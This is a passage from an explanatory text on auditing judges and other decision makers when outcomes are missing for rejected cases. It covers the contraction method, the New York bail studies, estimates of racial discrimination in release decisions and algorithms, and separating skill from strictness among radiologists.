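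To measure consistency, the researchers matched a case with two others that had similar records, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. In the matching, they gave more weight to important facts such as the type of offence and the defendant's age. The same magistrate decided both cases the same way about 76% of the time. Different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

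The agreement expected from guessing depends on how lenient each magistrate is. If two magistrates each granted bonds to a random 17.5% of defendants, they would agree 71% of the time, mostly because both would refuse. Agreement of 76% is only a little higher. But if one magistrate granted bonds at random to 5% of defendants and another to half of them, they would agree only 50% of the time. Agreement as low as 55% could therefore result largely from differences in leniency, even if the magistrates agreed about which defendants were the better risks.

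The researchers had also removed about 18% of the cases before making these comparisons, because no simple rule that fitted the magistrate's other decisions could explain them. This probably makes the magistrates look more consistent than they were. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the discarded cases and found an explanation every time. Some were errors on the form. In others the magistrate used private information that the database did not record, such as charges in another county or the severity of an assault that the data described only by its legal category. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody somewhere else.

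None of these figures measures how often the magistrates were right. A magistrate who refused a bond to everyone under 25 would be perfectly consistent but could be wrong every time. Disagreement is slightly more informative because it limits how high or low the magistrates' average accuracy can be. Suppose that two magistrates see identical cases, that each case has one right answer, and that they agree 55% of the time. In the other 45% exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy must be between 22.5% and 77.5%. If they agreed every time, their average could be anything from 0% to 100%.

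## Comparing strict and lenient judges with the contraction method

If two judges hear similar cases and one releases more people, the lenient judge's records include outcomes for some of the kinds of people the strict judge jails. Comparing the judges' outcomes can therefore reveal more than comparing their decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses this overlap to compare the judges with a model.

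### How contraction works

The auditor needs quasi-random assignment, judges who differ in leniency, and a model that gives every defendant a risk score. There are five steps:

1. Find the most lenient judge, or group of judges, and take all the cases they heard.
2. Leave the defendants they jailed in jail.
3. Rank the defendants they released from the highest predicted risk to the lowest.
4. Starting at the top of this list, move people to jail until the release rate equals a stricter judge's.
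5. Count the failures among the people still free, divide by all the cases the lenient judge heard, and compare the result with the stricter judge's failures per case heard.

If the lenient judge heard N cases and released A people, and the stricter judge's release rate is r, the fourth step moves A − rN people to jail.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 cases, and the two caseloads are alike. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. To match the strict judge's release rate, the auditor removes the 10 people with the highest risk scores from a model from the lenient judge's list of 90. If 6 of those 10 failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80. The lenient judge and the model together would have released as many people as the strict judge, with 3 fewer failures to appear.

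The auditor can also hold the number of missed hearings fixed and compare the number of extra detentions. If the 6 failures are spread evenly among the 10 people, jailing the riskiest 5 would prevent 3 failures and lower the total to the strict judge's 15. The model would then match the strict judge's result with 5 extra detentions instead of 10. Detaining 10 of the 90 at random would prevent about 2 failures and leave 16, so the strict judge did only slightly better than chance.

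None of these calculations requires a missing outcome. The 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail under the new policy, so it doesn't matter what they would have done if released. The lenient judge released the 10 people whom the model would jail, and the court recorded whether they came back, so the auditor can subtract their failures.

The result describes a lenient judge and a model working together. A model working alone might release some of the people whom the lenient judge jailed. If it released 4 of those 10, it would have to jail 14 of the other 90 to keep the release rate at 80%. If 8 of those 14 had failed to appear when the judge released them, 10 recorded failures would remain. The 4 newly released people have no recorded outcomes, so the total is between 10 and 14. The model still beats the strict judge in this example, but the range widens as the model and the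 lenient judge disagree about more people. Mathioudakis, in *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labeled Data*, lists how often the model and judge agree among the factors that affect contraction's accuracy.

### Whom New York's stricter judges chose to jail

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this approach to bail decisions in New York City. They began with 1,460,462 cases and removed those in which no judge had to choose between release and jail, mostly because the police had issued a ticket to appear in court or the case had ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 defendants, of whom judges released 73.6%. The researchers used 443,751 of these cases to build the model and 110,938 to test it, and set aside the other 203,338 for a final check.

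The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. It used the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed hearings) and the defendant's age, but no other demographic information. A local non-profit already gave the judges a release recommendation for each defendant, based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone and a New York address.

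To compare judges on similar cases, the researchers used 577 combinations of courthouse, month and day of the week in which at least five judges had sat. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. From most lenient to strictest, the groups released 82.9%, 76.3%, 73.3%, 69.4% and 60.6% of defendants.

Comparing strict and lenient judges helps to show whether judges knowingly released so many high-risk defendants because they thought jail was very harmful. If that were the whole explanation, a stricter judge would jail defendants at a lower level of risk, starting with the riskiest of those whom the lenient judges released.

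The second most lenient group of judges jailed 6.6 more defendants per 100 than the most lenient group. If they had chosen these extra defendants by predicted risk, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. (The figure is 12.0% and not 6.6% because the most lenient judges had already jailed nearly half of the people in that range.) In fact, only 33.2% of them did. The rest had lower predicted risk, and some were among the defendants with the lowest predicted risk of all. The stricter groups showed the same pattern.

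The stricter judges' choices prevented fewer missed hearings than the model's would have. If these judges had been spotting risks that the records don't show, their choices should have prevented more. The table compares the judges with the model, taking the most lenient group as the starting point.

| | Second most lenient group | Average of the four stricter groups |
|---|---|---|
| Extra detentions by the judges, per 100 defendants | 6.6 | 13.0 |
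| Reduction in missed hearings | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Reduction if the model had chosen the same number of people | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra detentions the model needs to match the judges' reduction, per 100 defendants | 2.8 | 6.3 |

The judges did better than random selection. The model's reduction in missed hearings was 62.3% larger than the strictest group's, a smaller advantage than the 103.0% it had over the second group. The judges seemed to largely agree on how to weigh the recorded facts, since stricter groups never released more people than more lenient ones at any level of predicted risk.

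An auditor can apply the same test to any ranking of defendants, including one from a simpler model. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their trees with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up fixed weights for each characteristic. The riskiest 1% of cases under each model overlapped by only 30.6%. Among released defendants flagged only by the trees, 54.4% failed to appear, compared with 40% of those flagged only by the regression. The researchers estimated that the trees' overall gains were 25% larger than the regression's, although the regression also outperformed the judges.

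A court could use these results without releasing anyone judges would have detained, by warning judges when they are about to release a defendant whose predicted risk is above a threshold. A threshold of about 40% would increase detentions by 2.9 per 100 defendants and reduce missed hearings by 11.8%, while a threshold of about 31% would increase detentions by 6.7 per 100 and reduce missed hearings by 23.4%. Both estimates use only recorded outcomes, but they assume that judges obey every warning. Judges would overrule some warnings, and the results could be better or worse depending on which ones.

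A judge who had aims besides preventing missed hearings might also have had good reason to rank people differently, a problem the researchers call omitted payoff bias. Ashesh Rambachan has since re-examined the New York decisions and estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

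### Whether the lenient judges had better information

In the small example, the model started from a list that the lenient judge had already screened. Suppose that this judge was unusually good at spotting people who would flee, and that all 10 people the judge jailed would have missed court. The judge would then deserve much of the credit for the low total of 12 failures. The comparison with the strict judge would still be correct, but a court that gave the same model to an ordinary judge would get worse results.

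To credit the model with the gains, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to assume that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using private information. More precisely, they assumed that defendants with the same predicted risk fail to appear equally often whether a lenient or a strict judge released them. This could easily be false, since judges can differ in skill as well as in leniency. The researchers checked it in two ways.

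For the first check, they trained a model only on defendants whom the most lenient group of judges had released, and used it to predict failures among those whom the stricter groups had released. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at screening out hidden risks, the people they released would have been safer than their records suggested, and the model would have predicted too few failures for the stricter judges. The model's predictions were close to the actual failure rates in all four groups, at every level of risk.

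This is reassuring, but we would expect a somewhat different result if every judge had the same useful private information. In the example of the warning sign, the judge who released 700 of 1,000 defendants had a failure rate of 10%. A more lenient colleague who noticed the same sign but released 900 would have a rate of about 19%. A model trained on the colleague's cases would predict far too many failures for the first judge. Predictions that match the outcomes suggest either that private information matters little in the cases on which New York judges differ, or that lenient judges are more skilled by just enough to hide its effect. The second explanation would require a similar coincidence in four separate groups.

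The second check compared each judge with themselves. Judges released more people in some courthouses and months than in others. The researchers estimated this equation for released defendants:

Y = γ₀ + γ₁ × predicted risk + γ₂ × (release rate there − the judge's overall release rate) + error

They reasoned that a judge who releases more people than usual, given their records, may have seen something reassuring about them. If that information is useful, fewer of those people should fail to appear than their records predict, so γ₂ should be negative. The estimate was 0.012, with a standard error of 0.012. When a judge's release rate was 10 percentage points above their own average, the failure rate was about 0.12 points higher than predicted, too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

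Useful private information could also push γ₂ in the other direction. If a judge releases more people because the jail is full, the extra people are the ones the judge was more worried about, so failures should rise. In the warning-sign example, the rise in failures is equivalent to a γ₂ of about 0.44, far above the New York estimate. But if judges sometimes release more people because the defendants seem safer and sometimes because the jail is full, the two effects could partly cancel out. The check is therefore better evidence against a large effect of either kind than against private information in general.

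### Re-ranking every defendant

Contraction can show that a court is choosing the wrong additional people to jail, but most courts would also want to know whom they could safely release. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a policy that ignored the judges' decisions, ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released the safest.

Because this policy would free some people whom the judges had jailed, the researchers imputed their outcomes. They divided the data into three parts and used one to train the model that ranked defendants, another to estimate failure rates for people with similar records, and the last to test the policy. Keeping the first two separate meant that errors in the ranking model could not make the policy look better than it was. For each person the policy would release, they used the actual outcome if a judge had also released that person and the estimated failure rate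 if not.

Under the judges' decisions, 11.3% of all defendants went free and then missed court. In the 2018 journal version of the study, Kleinberg and colleagues report that re-ranking could reduce missed hearings by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed hearings. For every 1,000 defendants, that means as few as about 85 missed hearings instead of 113, or as few as about 153 people in jail instead of 264. The model also outperformed each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, so the gains did not come from one or two especially poor judges.

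These figures depend on the assumption that jailed and released defendants with the same recorded characteristics are equally risky (selection on observables). The researchers give the example of gang tattoos, which judges can see but the data omit. If tattooed defendants were much riskier and judges jailed all the young defendants who had tattoos, imputation would make a policy of releasing every young defendant look much safer than it would be.

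Most of the gains come from jailing people whom judges had released, so missing outcomes are less of a danger than they might seem. Re-ranking at a fixed release rate amounts to a series of swaps, in which a high-risk person goes to jail and a lower-risk person comes out. The researchers split each swap into two steps. The first replaces a free high-risk person with a hypothetical average defendant, and the second replaces that defendant with the person coming out of jail. The first step accounted for most of the improvement, and its benefit comes from recorded outcomes. After enough swaps, the model was releasing people who were riskier than average, because jailing the remaining high-risk people more than offset the added risk.

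Kleinberg and colleagues then asked how much of their result would hold if the people in jail were far riskier than their records suggested. Suppose that the most lenient judges release 80% of defendants with a certain predicted risk. The released defendants fail to appear at the predicted rate, so the researchers kept that rate for up to 80% of all defendants at that risk level. They multiplied the predicted risk of the remaining 20% by a factor α, capping the result at 100%. In the most extreme version, they assumed that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear.

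Even then, 58.3% of the reduction in missed hearings and 44.2% of the reduction in detention remained. Applying these proportions to the headline figures gives about 14% fewer missed hearings (about 97 per 1,000 defendants instead of 113) or about 19% fewer people in jail (about 215 per 1,000 instead of 264). Private information is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

The bounds in this worst case are narrower than those from a single court's file. Comparing judges reveals outcomes for many of the kinds of people whom the average judge jails, so outcomes remain unknown only for the 17.1% whom even the lenient judges jailed. The model gives everyone with the same recorded characteristics the same score, so only the average risk at each score level affects the result, and the researchers do not have to identify which jailed defendants a lenient judge would have released.

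They repeated the main exercise with 151,461 people arrested for felonies between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban US counties. In most of these counties, judges were supposed to consider new crimes as well as missed hearings, so the model predicted whether a defendant would do either. Re-ranking reduced failures by 18.8% at the same release rate, or detention by 24.5% at the same failure rate. The policy released people whom judges had jailed, so these estimates also relied on outcomes nobody had observed.

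### A model of the judges' own decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict judges' release decisions, without using data on what happened to the defendants afterwards. They then simulated releasing defendants in order, starting with those the model predicted a judge was most likely to release. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, a term the researchers trace to Robyn Dawes in 1971. The model outperformed the judges by a wide margin.

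In New York, replacing judges with a model that predicted their own decisions improved the results. This would not happen if departures from the usual pattern mostly reflected useful private information. In the example of the warning sign, the same replacement would more than double the number of missed hearings. On balance, then, unrecorded influences made the New York judges' decisions worse. The researchers suggest that these influences might include a judge's mood, or a striking feature of the case, such as the defendant's appearance, that gets too much weight.

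Judges may still have some useful information. A judge who correctly recognises danger in 1 case out of 20 but reacts to something irrelevant in 5 others could do worse than a model that takes neither into account. The model also benefits from combining the decisions of many judges, which averages out their individual habits. A court might therefore benefit from more consistent judges even without adopting a risk model.

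### Limits of contraction

Contraction cannot estimate outcomes at release rates above that of the most lenient judges, because it can only remove people from the group those judges released. In New York, the limit is 82.9%. The headline 41.9% reduction in detention would require a release rate of about 85%, just above that limit. Contraction can still show that a strict judge could jail fewer people with no more missed hearings.

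The method also needs many cases, because the estimate for the model comes entirely from the most lenient decision makers. In the example with 100 cases per judge, the model's advantage was 3 missed hearings, with a standard error of about 5. Each judge would need roughly 1,000 cases before an advantage of 3 per 100 could be clearly distinguished from chance. Grouping judges into fifths, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, helps by pooling their cases.

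Small caseloads can also bias the comparison. Among many judges with 100 cases each, the one who appears most lenient may have had an unusually safe set of defendants. Those defendants would also miss fewer hearings, which would make the model look better than it is. The bias shrinks as caseloads grow.

*The Selective Labels Problem* tested contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and reported that it was useful for comparing human decisions with a model's predictions. Outside the courts, the auditor has to check that strict and lenient decision makers receive similar cases. If an insurer sends its most suspicious claims to its strictest staff, or if sicker patients seek out certain doctors, a difference in results may be due to the cases rather than the decisions.

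The auditor must also know what happens after a rejection. An untested patient, for example, can still have a heart attack. Contraction could estimate how many blocked arteries doctors would find if they ordered fewer tests. But to estimate how many heart attacks would follow, the auditor would also need to know how much the tests and the resulting treatment had helped.

### Modelling the missing outcomes

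Mathioudakis proposes a statistical model that fills in the missing outcomes, and so can evaluate release rates that no judge has tried. As in Heckman's model, one equation describes the decision and another describes the outcome. With X and Z measured so that higher values mean greater risk, they are:

P(D = 1) = f(aⱼ − bX − cZ)

P(Y* = 1) = f(α + βX + γZ)

Here f is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each judge j has a separate value of a, the judge's leniency. Z is the private information, and the method assumes that it follows a bell curve.

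The judges' decisions provide clues about Z. If a judge jails someone whose record looks safe, Z was probably high, so that person's risk is greater than the record alone suggests. If the record was already alarming, the decision reveals little about Z. Being jailed by a lenient judge is a stronger sign of hidden risk than being jailed by a strict one. A computer draws many sets of plausible values for Z and the other unknowns, fills in the missing outcomes for each set, and averages the resulting failure rates.

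Researchers can check the estimates in simulations, where they know every outcome. In one set of tests, 50 simulated judges each heard 100 cases and released between 10% and 90% of defendants. Contraction and the new method both came close to the true failure rates, while ordinary imputation did poorly. The new method's estimates varied less between simulated datasets because it used every judge's cases. It also stayed accurate when private information mattered five times as much as the recorded characteristics, whereas contraction became less accurate.

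These tests favoured the new method, because the simulated private information followed the same bell curve that the method assumes. A harder test used real outcomes for 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Artificial judges released the people with the lowest scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The model being evaluated did not have the COMPAS score, so it served as the judges' private information. Contraction's errors grew as the number of judges rose from 12 to 48, because each judge then had fewer cases. The new method had smaller errors throughout.

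In another simulation, no judge released more than half of the defendants, so contraction gave no estimates above a release rate of 50%. The new method gave estimates above that rate, but they became less accurate at the highest release rates, where there were no recorded outcomes to correct the assumed curve.

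## Estimating the risk of everyone, including those detained

Contraction cannot be used to estimate the risk of defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) presents a method for estimating how many jailed defendants would have caused trouble if released, without identifying which ones. The method requires the average risk of the whole pool of defendants, which is not in the records. An auditor who has that number can calculate the error rates of every judge who draws cases from the pool.

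### From average risk to error rates

Suppose a judge releases a share R of defendants, and a share F of all defendants go free and then fail to appear. Both figures are in the records. Let m be the share of all defendants who would fail to appear if everyone were released. The released defendants account for F of these failures, so the remaining m − F must be people in jail. The judge jailed a share 1 − R in total, and the rest of them would have come to court:

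mistaken rejections = (1 − R) − (m − F)

For the judge who jailed the 300 people with a warning sign, R is 0.70, F is 0.07 and m is 0.22. The formula gives 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, which matches the 150 people this judge jailed by mistake in the example. For the judge who jailed 300 people at random, F is 0.154, and the formula gives 0.234, or 234 people. The auditor can now tell the two judges apart. Of the 780 defendants who would have come to court, the first judge released 630 and the second released 546.

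Quasi-random assignment makes this practical because it makes m the same for every judge. Without it, the auditor would have to estimate average risk separately for each caseload. But any error in m carries over in full to the auditor's result. An auditor who believed m was 25% would conclude that the first judge had wrongly jailed 120 people instead of 150.

### Extending the line to full release

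If a judge released everyone, the failure rate in that judge's cases would be m. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues estimate what the rate would be. They plot each judge as a point, with the judge's release rate on the horizontal axis and the failure rate among released defendants on the vertical axis. The failure rate tends to rise with the release rate, because lenient judges release riskier people. The researchers fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where its height is the estimate of m.

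A simple model, adapted from one in their paper, shows when a straight line would be correct. Suppose each judge ranks defendants by apparent risk and releases the safest first. Suppose also that true risk rises steadily along judge j's ranking, by a total of sⱼ from the safest person to the riskiest. The failure rate among the people this judge releases is then

m − ½ × sⱼ × (1 − Rⱼ)

The number sⱼ measures skill, and is zero for a judge who ranks people at random. At a release rate of 100% the second term disappears, so the formula gives m for every judge. If strict and lenient judges are equally skilled on average, the points scatter around a single straight line that reaches m at a release rate of 100%. If skill changes steadily with leniency, they scatter around a quadratic curve that reaches m at the same rate. The judges don't have to agree on who is risky, so the method doesn't require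 monotonicity, the assumption that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would.

In the warning-sign example, a straight line through the failure rates of the judge who released 700 defendants and the colleague who released 900 reaches 23.3% at full release, close to the true 22%. If the colleague had released only 800, with a failure rate of 15%, the line would have reached 25%. Like Heckman's bell curve, the line overshoots because risk in the example has only two levels, so the true curve flattens as the release rate rises. The overshoot grows as the line extends further beyond the data.

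### The New York estimates

Arnold and colleagues studied 595,186 cases heard by 268 New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. They defined misconduct as missing a required court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. They estimated average risk separately for white and Black defendants, using three curves. The third, a local linear fit, gives the most weight to the judges whose release rates were closest to 100%.

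The last column of the table applies the formula for mistaken rejections to their figures.

| Curve | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants | Implied share of detained defendants who would not have committed misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 43% |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 48% |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 35% |

By all of these estimates, the judges jailed many people who would have stayed out of trouble. But the number depends heavily on the curve. Judges detained only about 27% of defendants, so a difference of a few percentage points in average risk corresponds to a large share of the detained group.

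The most lenient judges had release rates above 90%, so the curves extend about 10 points beyond the data. The gap may be larger, because the release rates are adjusted for the courtroom and the time of the shift. A judge plotted above 90% may have released a smaller share of defendants while working in courts with riskier ones. The adjustment assumes that a given court and time affect every judge's release rate by the same amount.

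To avoid extending the curve, the researchers also calculated worst-case bounds from the typical misconduct rate for a judge who releases 90% of defendants. These bounds put average risk between 27.7% and 37.7% for white defendants and between 34.9% and 44.9% for Black defendants. The local linear estimate for Black defendants is near the top of its range. It implies that about 87% of the Black defendants whom such a judge detains would commit misconduct if released, while the straight line implies about 51%, and which is closer cannot be determined from the records.

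Arnold and colleagues tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could check. They used the records to predict misconduct for every defendant, detained or released, and then estimated the average prediction for all defendants by extending the curves from the released defendants alone. The results were close to the true averages, although the margin of error for the local linear curve narrowly missed the true figure for white defendants. This is good evidence that the curves handle recorded differences between defendants, but weaker evidence about private information, since the predictions use none.

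### White and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential

New York judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Adjusting for court and time reduces the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points. A gap like this can arise even if judges treat equally risky people alike. In their *Online Appendix*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull give the example of a judge who releases 80% of people who would behave and 20% of people who would not, whichever group they belong to. The judge releases 65 people from a group of 100 in which 25 would misbehave, but only 35 from a group of 100 in which 75 would.

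The researchers therefore compare release rates among people with the same misconduct potential, meaning that all of them would commit misconduct if released or none of them would. Once the average risk for each race is known, the subtraction used earlier gives the number of people of each kind whom the judges released. The figures below use the local linear estimates.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
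|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate, adjusted for court and time | 76.5% | 69.7% | 6.8 points |
| Release rate among those who would not commit misconduct | 85.5% | 83.1% | 2.4 points |
| Release rate among those who would | 59.4% | 52.4% | 7.0 points |

About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so the average gap at equal misconduct potential is 0.61 × 2.4 + 0.39 × 7.0, or 4.2 points. This is 62% of the adjusted gap in release rates. The other 38% reflects the higher estimated risk of Black defendants. With either the straight line or the quadratic curve, the gap is 5.4 points, or 79% of the adjusted gap, so the finding of unequal treatment depends less on the choice of curve than the number of mistaken rejections does. With only the bounds from judges who release 90% of defendants, the gap is between 3.5 and 7.3 points.

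If average risk is 34.6% for white defendants, it would have to be 51.6% for Black defendants to eliminate the gap. That is well above the highest value consistent with the 90% bounds. The evidence was weaker when each judge's rates were allowed to follow a separate trend over time. The estimated gap remained positive, between 2.7 and 4.6 points, but the standard errors became too large to rule out zero.

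They chose this measure to fit the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects, regardless of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job. For a similar reason, the researchers do not adjust for criminal history. If the police arrest Black people more readily, Black defendants will have longer records than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A judge who relies on those records will jail more of the Black defendants, and adjusting for the records would hide part of this effect. With the adjustment, the gap falls to 3.5 points.

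Biased policing could also distort the measure of misconduct, which includes new arrests. The method would then overstate the risk of Black defendants and understate the gap. Counting only missed court dates gives a gap of 5.1 points. Biased policing affects this measure less, and it is the one New York law required judges to consider.

The researchers estimate that 87% of judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. The gap was smaller among newly appointed judges, lenient judges and judges who saw a higher share of Black defendants.

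### Racial bias and statistical discrimination

A racial gap among defendants with equal misconduct potential can have more than one cause. A racially biased judge applies a stricter standard to Black defendants, out of hostility or because the judge overestimates their risk. Under statistical discrimination, a judge predicts risk accurately and applies the same standard to everyone, but the predictions depend on race or on facts associated with it. Since the judge can't know who would misbehave, a higher average risk in one group raises the predicted risk of all its members, including those who wouldn't misbehave.

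To separate these causes, Arnold and colleagues had to model how judges decide. In their model, a judge sees a noisy signal of whether a defendant would commit misconduct, combines it with the average risk for the defendant's race, and releases the defendant if the predicted risk is below a threshold. Racial bias means the threshold differs by race. The noise can also differ by race, and both the threshold and the noise can differ between judges.

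The data are not quite enough to estimate this model. For each race, there are 536 numbers, a release rate and a misconduct rate for each of the 268 judges. But the model has a threshold and a noise level to estimate for each judge, plus the average risk, which makes 537 unknowns. The researchers solve this by assuming that thresholds and the logarithm of skill follow bell-shaped distributions across judges.

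They estimate that white defendants at the margin of release had a 65.1% risk of misconduct, compared with 57.6% for Black defendants. Judges therefore seem to have accepted more risk from white defendants. The difference is a little less than twice its standard error of 3.8 points, so the evidence of bias is only moderately strong. The evidence also depends on how quickly risk rises in the model as judges release more people. The model cannot distinguish hostility from mistaken beliefs about risk.

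The signals were noisier for Black defendants. A judge who learns little about a defendant relies more on the group average. Because average risk was well below the release threshold, noisier signals led judges to release more Black defendants.

This makes it hard to say how much of the gap comes from bias. In the model, white defendants are 4.7 points more likely to go free than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. If judges removed the bias by releasing more Black defendants, the gap would reverse to 4.2 points in Black defendants' favor. If they removed it by jailing more white defendants, the reversal would be only 0.6 points. If the bias were removed and the signals were equally noisy for both groups, the higher average risk of Black defendants would by itself produce a gap of 3.9 or 6.2 points, depending on which group's figures changed. A test for bias that uses only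 defendants near the margin would miss this statistical discrimination.

The model was also used to simulate quotas that a court might set to correct its judges' decisions. Quotas based on the estimated gaps in release rates at equal misconduct potential almost eliminated unequal treatment. Quotas that equalised raw release rates overcorrected, leaving white defendants 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points less likely to be released than comparable Black defendants.

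### Measuring and removing discrimination in algorithms

The same method works for an algorithm's recommendations. An algorithm can score everyone, including people in jail, so only the outcomes are missing. For each race, let t be the share of defendants the algorithm would release, and let q be the share whom it would release and who would commit misconduct. The algorithm's release rate is then q/m among people who would commit misconduct and (t − q)/(1 − m) among people who would not.

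The auditor knows t and has already estimated m. To estimate q, the auditor calculates the share of each judge's released defendants who both committed misconduct and would have been released by the algorithm, then extrapolates these shares to a release rate of 100%.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied this to boosted decision trees similar to those in the New York bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues. Although the algorithm did not use race, at the city's actual release rate it would have released white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, compared with 4.2 points for the judges. Most of this gap was among people who would commit misconduct. The algorithm would release an estimated 65% of white defendants in this group and 49% of Black defendants. A simpler regression model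 had a gap of 6.7 points.

The algorithm's gap was 1.2 points smaller when the researchers measured it using only released defendants. Ignoring the missing outcomes would therefore have made little difference here, but the researchers needed the extrapolation to know that.

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), the researchers trace such gaps to the facts an algorithm uses. They consider scores that add up recorded facts, each multiplied by a weight. Let βₖ be the weight on fact k, and Γₖ the average difference in that fact between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The difference in their scores is

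Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + Γ₃β₃ + …

Suppose a score adds 4 points for each earlier conviction, and Black defendants average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Convictions then add 2 points to the gap between the two groups' average scores. To remove the gap, the researchers subtract Γₖ (half a conviction in this example) from fact k for every Black defendant and retrain the model on the adjusted facts.

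Calculating Γₖ requires knowing how misconduct relates to race and to each recorded fact among all defendants. The researchers estimate each relationship by extending a curve across judges to the point where every defendant is released. By contrast, the exact results in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* rely on selection on observables.

A conventional model using 12 recorded facts scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted model removed this difference and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%, which the researchers call a rare "free lunch". The greater accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes. That correction alone lowered the error by about 12.5% and left the racial gap almost unchanged. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly. The error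 for the full population is also estimated from the extended curves, so the improvement depends on the same assumption as the correction.

A court might not be allowed to use the adjusted model. The researchers note that their adjustment explicitly uses race, so it could break the rules against treating people differently because of race, but that a conventional score could break the rules on disparate impact.

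### What several decision makers can and cannot reveal

When cases reach judges by rota, the judge's identity is an instrumental variable, something that affects the decision but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao use this idea in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2025) to work out what an auditor can learn about the risk of people with a given record. They assume that decision makers differ in whom they accept, that assignment is unrelated to private information, and that the decision maker affects what the auditor observes only through the decision to accept or reject.

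Even if all of this is true, the data do not determine the exact risk for everyone. With two judges, the standard instrumental-variable formula divides the difference in their failures by the difference in their releases. For the two judges who responded to the warning sign, this gives (0.17 − 0.07) / (0.90 − 0.70), or 50%. That is the risk of the 200 extra people whom the lenient judge released, while the risk for everyone is 22%.

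Chen and colleagues prove that the formula gives the risk for everyone only under a further condition. Among people with the same record, the hidden facts that make judges differ over whether to accept someone must be uncorrelated with that person's risk. The example violates this condition because the two judges differ only over people with the warning sign. The condition would hold if the lenient judge released an extra 20% of the people with the sign and an extra 20% of those without it. These extra people would then be typical of the whole pool, and 22% of them would fail. The condition would also hold if the records contained everything relevant to risk. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings.

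Without it, the auditor can still combine the worst-case bounds from each judge's file. Because all the judges share the same pool, the true risk must lie within every judge's bounds. In the example, the lenient judge's range of 17% to 27% lies inside the strict judge's. A third judge who released 800 of 1,000 defendants at random would have 176 failures, which raises the lower bound to 17.6%. A stricter judge can therefore add information by choosing different people. Chen and colleagues prove that their assumptions alone cannot narrow the range further. The straight line drawn earlier gave 23.3%, which is inside this range, but the only reason to prefer that value to others in the range is the assumed shape of the curve.

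They also train models using these ranges. For a yes-or-no outcome, they try to minimise the largest gap the data allow between the model's error rate and that of the best possible model. In effect, the model predicts failure for people whose range of possible risk has a midpoint above 50%.

To test it, they took 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment, simulated ten loan officers whose decisions depended on a hidden factor, and concealed the outcomes of the loans these officers would have refused. Reweighting the loans with visible outcomes by their recorded characteristics did about as well as making no correction. The method based on ranges was more accurate, and its advantage grew as the hidden factor influenced the officers more. It even outperformed the exact formula in a simulation designed to suit that formula. The researchers suggest this is because the formula requires estimating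 a ratio, which is often difficult. When officers accept similar shares of applicants, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the data can greatly change the answer.

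## Separating skill from strictness among radiologists

Decision makers who receive similar cases but accept different shares of them may differ in strictness or in how well they rank the cases. The remedy depends on which it is, because a guideline could bring an unusually strict judge into line with colleagues but would not help a judge who can't tell which defendants are risky. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated strictness from skill among radiologists who check chest X-rays for pneumonia.

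The outcome is missing for patients whom a radiologist diagnoses with pneumonia, because they take antibiotics and it is often impossible to tell afterwards whether they had it. A patient who has pneumonia and goes home untreated tends to get worse and come back. Clearing a patient is therefore like releasing a defendant, because it reveals the outcome. A missed case of pneumonia is a mistaken acceptance, and an unnecessary diagnosis is a mistaken rejection. A strict radiologist is one who diagnoses many patients.

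### Monotonicity with four patients

Many studies that compare decision makers assume monotonicity, which means that a lenient decision maker would accept everyone a strict one would. The econometrician Edward Vytlacil showed in 2002 that this is equivalent to assuming that all decision makers rank the cases in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for acceptance.

Suppose that Ann and Ben have pneumonia, that Cal and Dee do not, and that three radiologists each read all four X-rays.

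| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Clears | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed | Ann | Ben, Cal, Dee | Ben |
| Shah | Ann, Ben | Cal, Dee | Nobody |
| Todd | Ben, Cal, Dee | Ann | Ann |

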